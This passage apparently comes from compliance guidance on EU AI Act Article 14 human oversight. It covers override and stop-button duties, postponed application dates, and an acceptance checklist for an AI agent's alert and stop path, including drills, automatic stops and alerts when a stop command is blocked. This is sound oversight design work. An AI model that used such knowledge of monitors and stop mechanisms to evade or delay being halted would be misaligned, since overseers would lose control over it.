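- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 sets no maximum time for detecting a fault, responding to an alert or stopping the system, and no limit on the share of deadlines that can be missed. The oversight measures it requires must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so an authority could reasonably object to a stop that takes 10 minutes when the harm happens in 2. The provider has to work out the times itself, and drills and stop tests are an obvious way to gather evidence for them.

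These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

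For machinery, the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Companies can check the amended wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes to the act.

An agent that cleans up a customer database is probably not high-risk under the act, but one that screens job applicants probably is.

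### Acceptance checklist

Someone who didn't build the escalation path should answer these questions from the records alone. A missing record counts as "no". If any answer is "no", the company should take away the agent's permission to delete live records unattended until the problem is fixed.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Does the alert give the deadline for the stop command as a clock time? | Latest test alert |
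| Does every shift have a named owner for the alert? | Rota |
| Did all five readers state the problem, deadline and action correctly? | Comprehension test answers |
| Has the company recalculated the window since the last change to detection or stopping? | Dated calculation and change log |
| Did the latest unannounced night drill end with the right command inside the window? | Drill log |
| Is the 95th-percentile night-time response shorter than the window, with unanswered alerts included? | Response log |
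| Is the share of missed deadlines within the limit the company chose? | Response log and written limit |
| Has everyone on the rota stopped a test agent from their own phone? | Command log |
| Did the latest stop test halt every copy of the agent within the stopping time? | Database log |
| Did the automatic stop work when testers left an alert unanswered? | Alert log and database log |
| Did a new alert go out when testers blocked the stop command? | Alert log |
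| Has somebody compared every alert closed last month with what actually happened? | Signed review |
| Has the company repeated all three tests since the last change to the agent, monitor or alert? | Test dates and change log |
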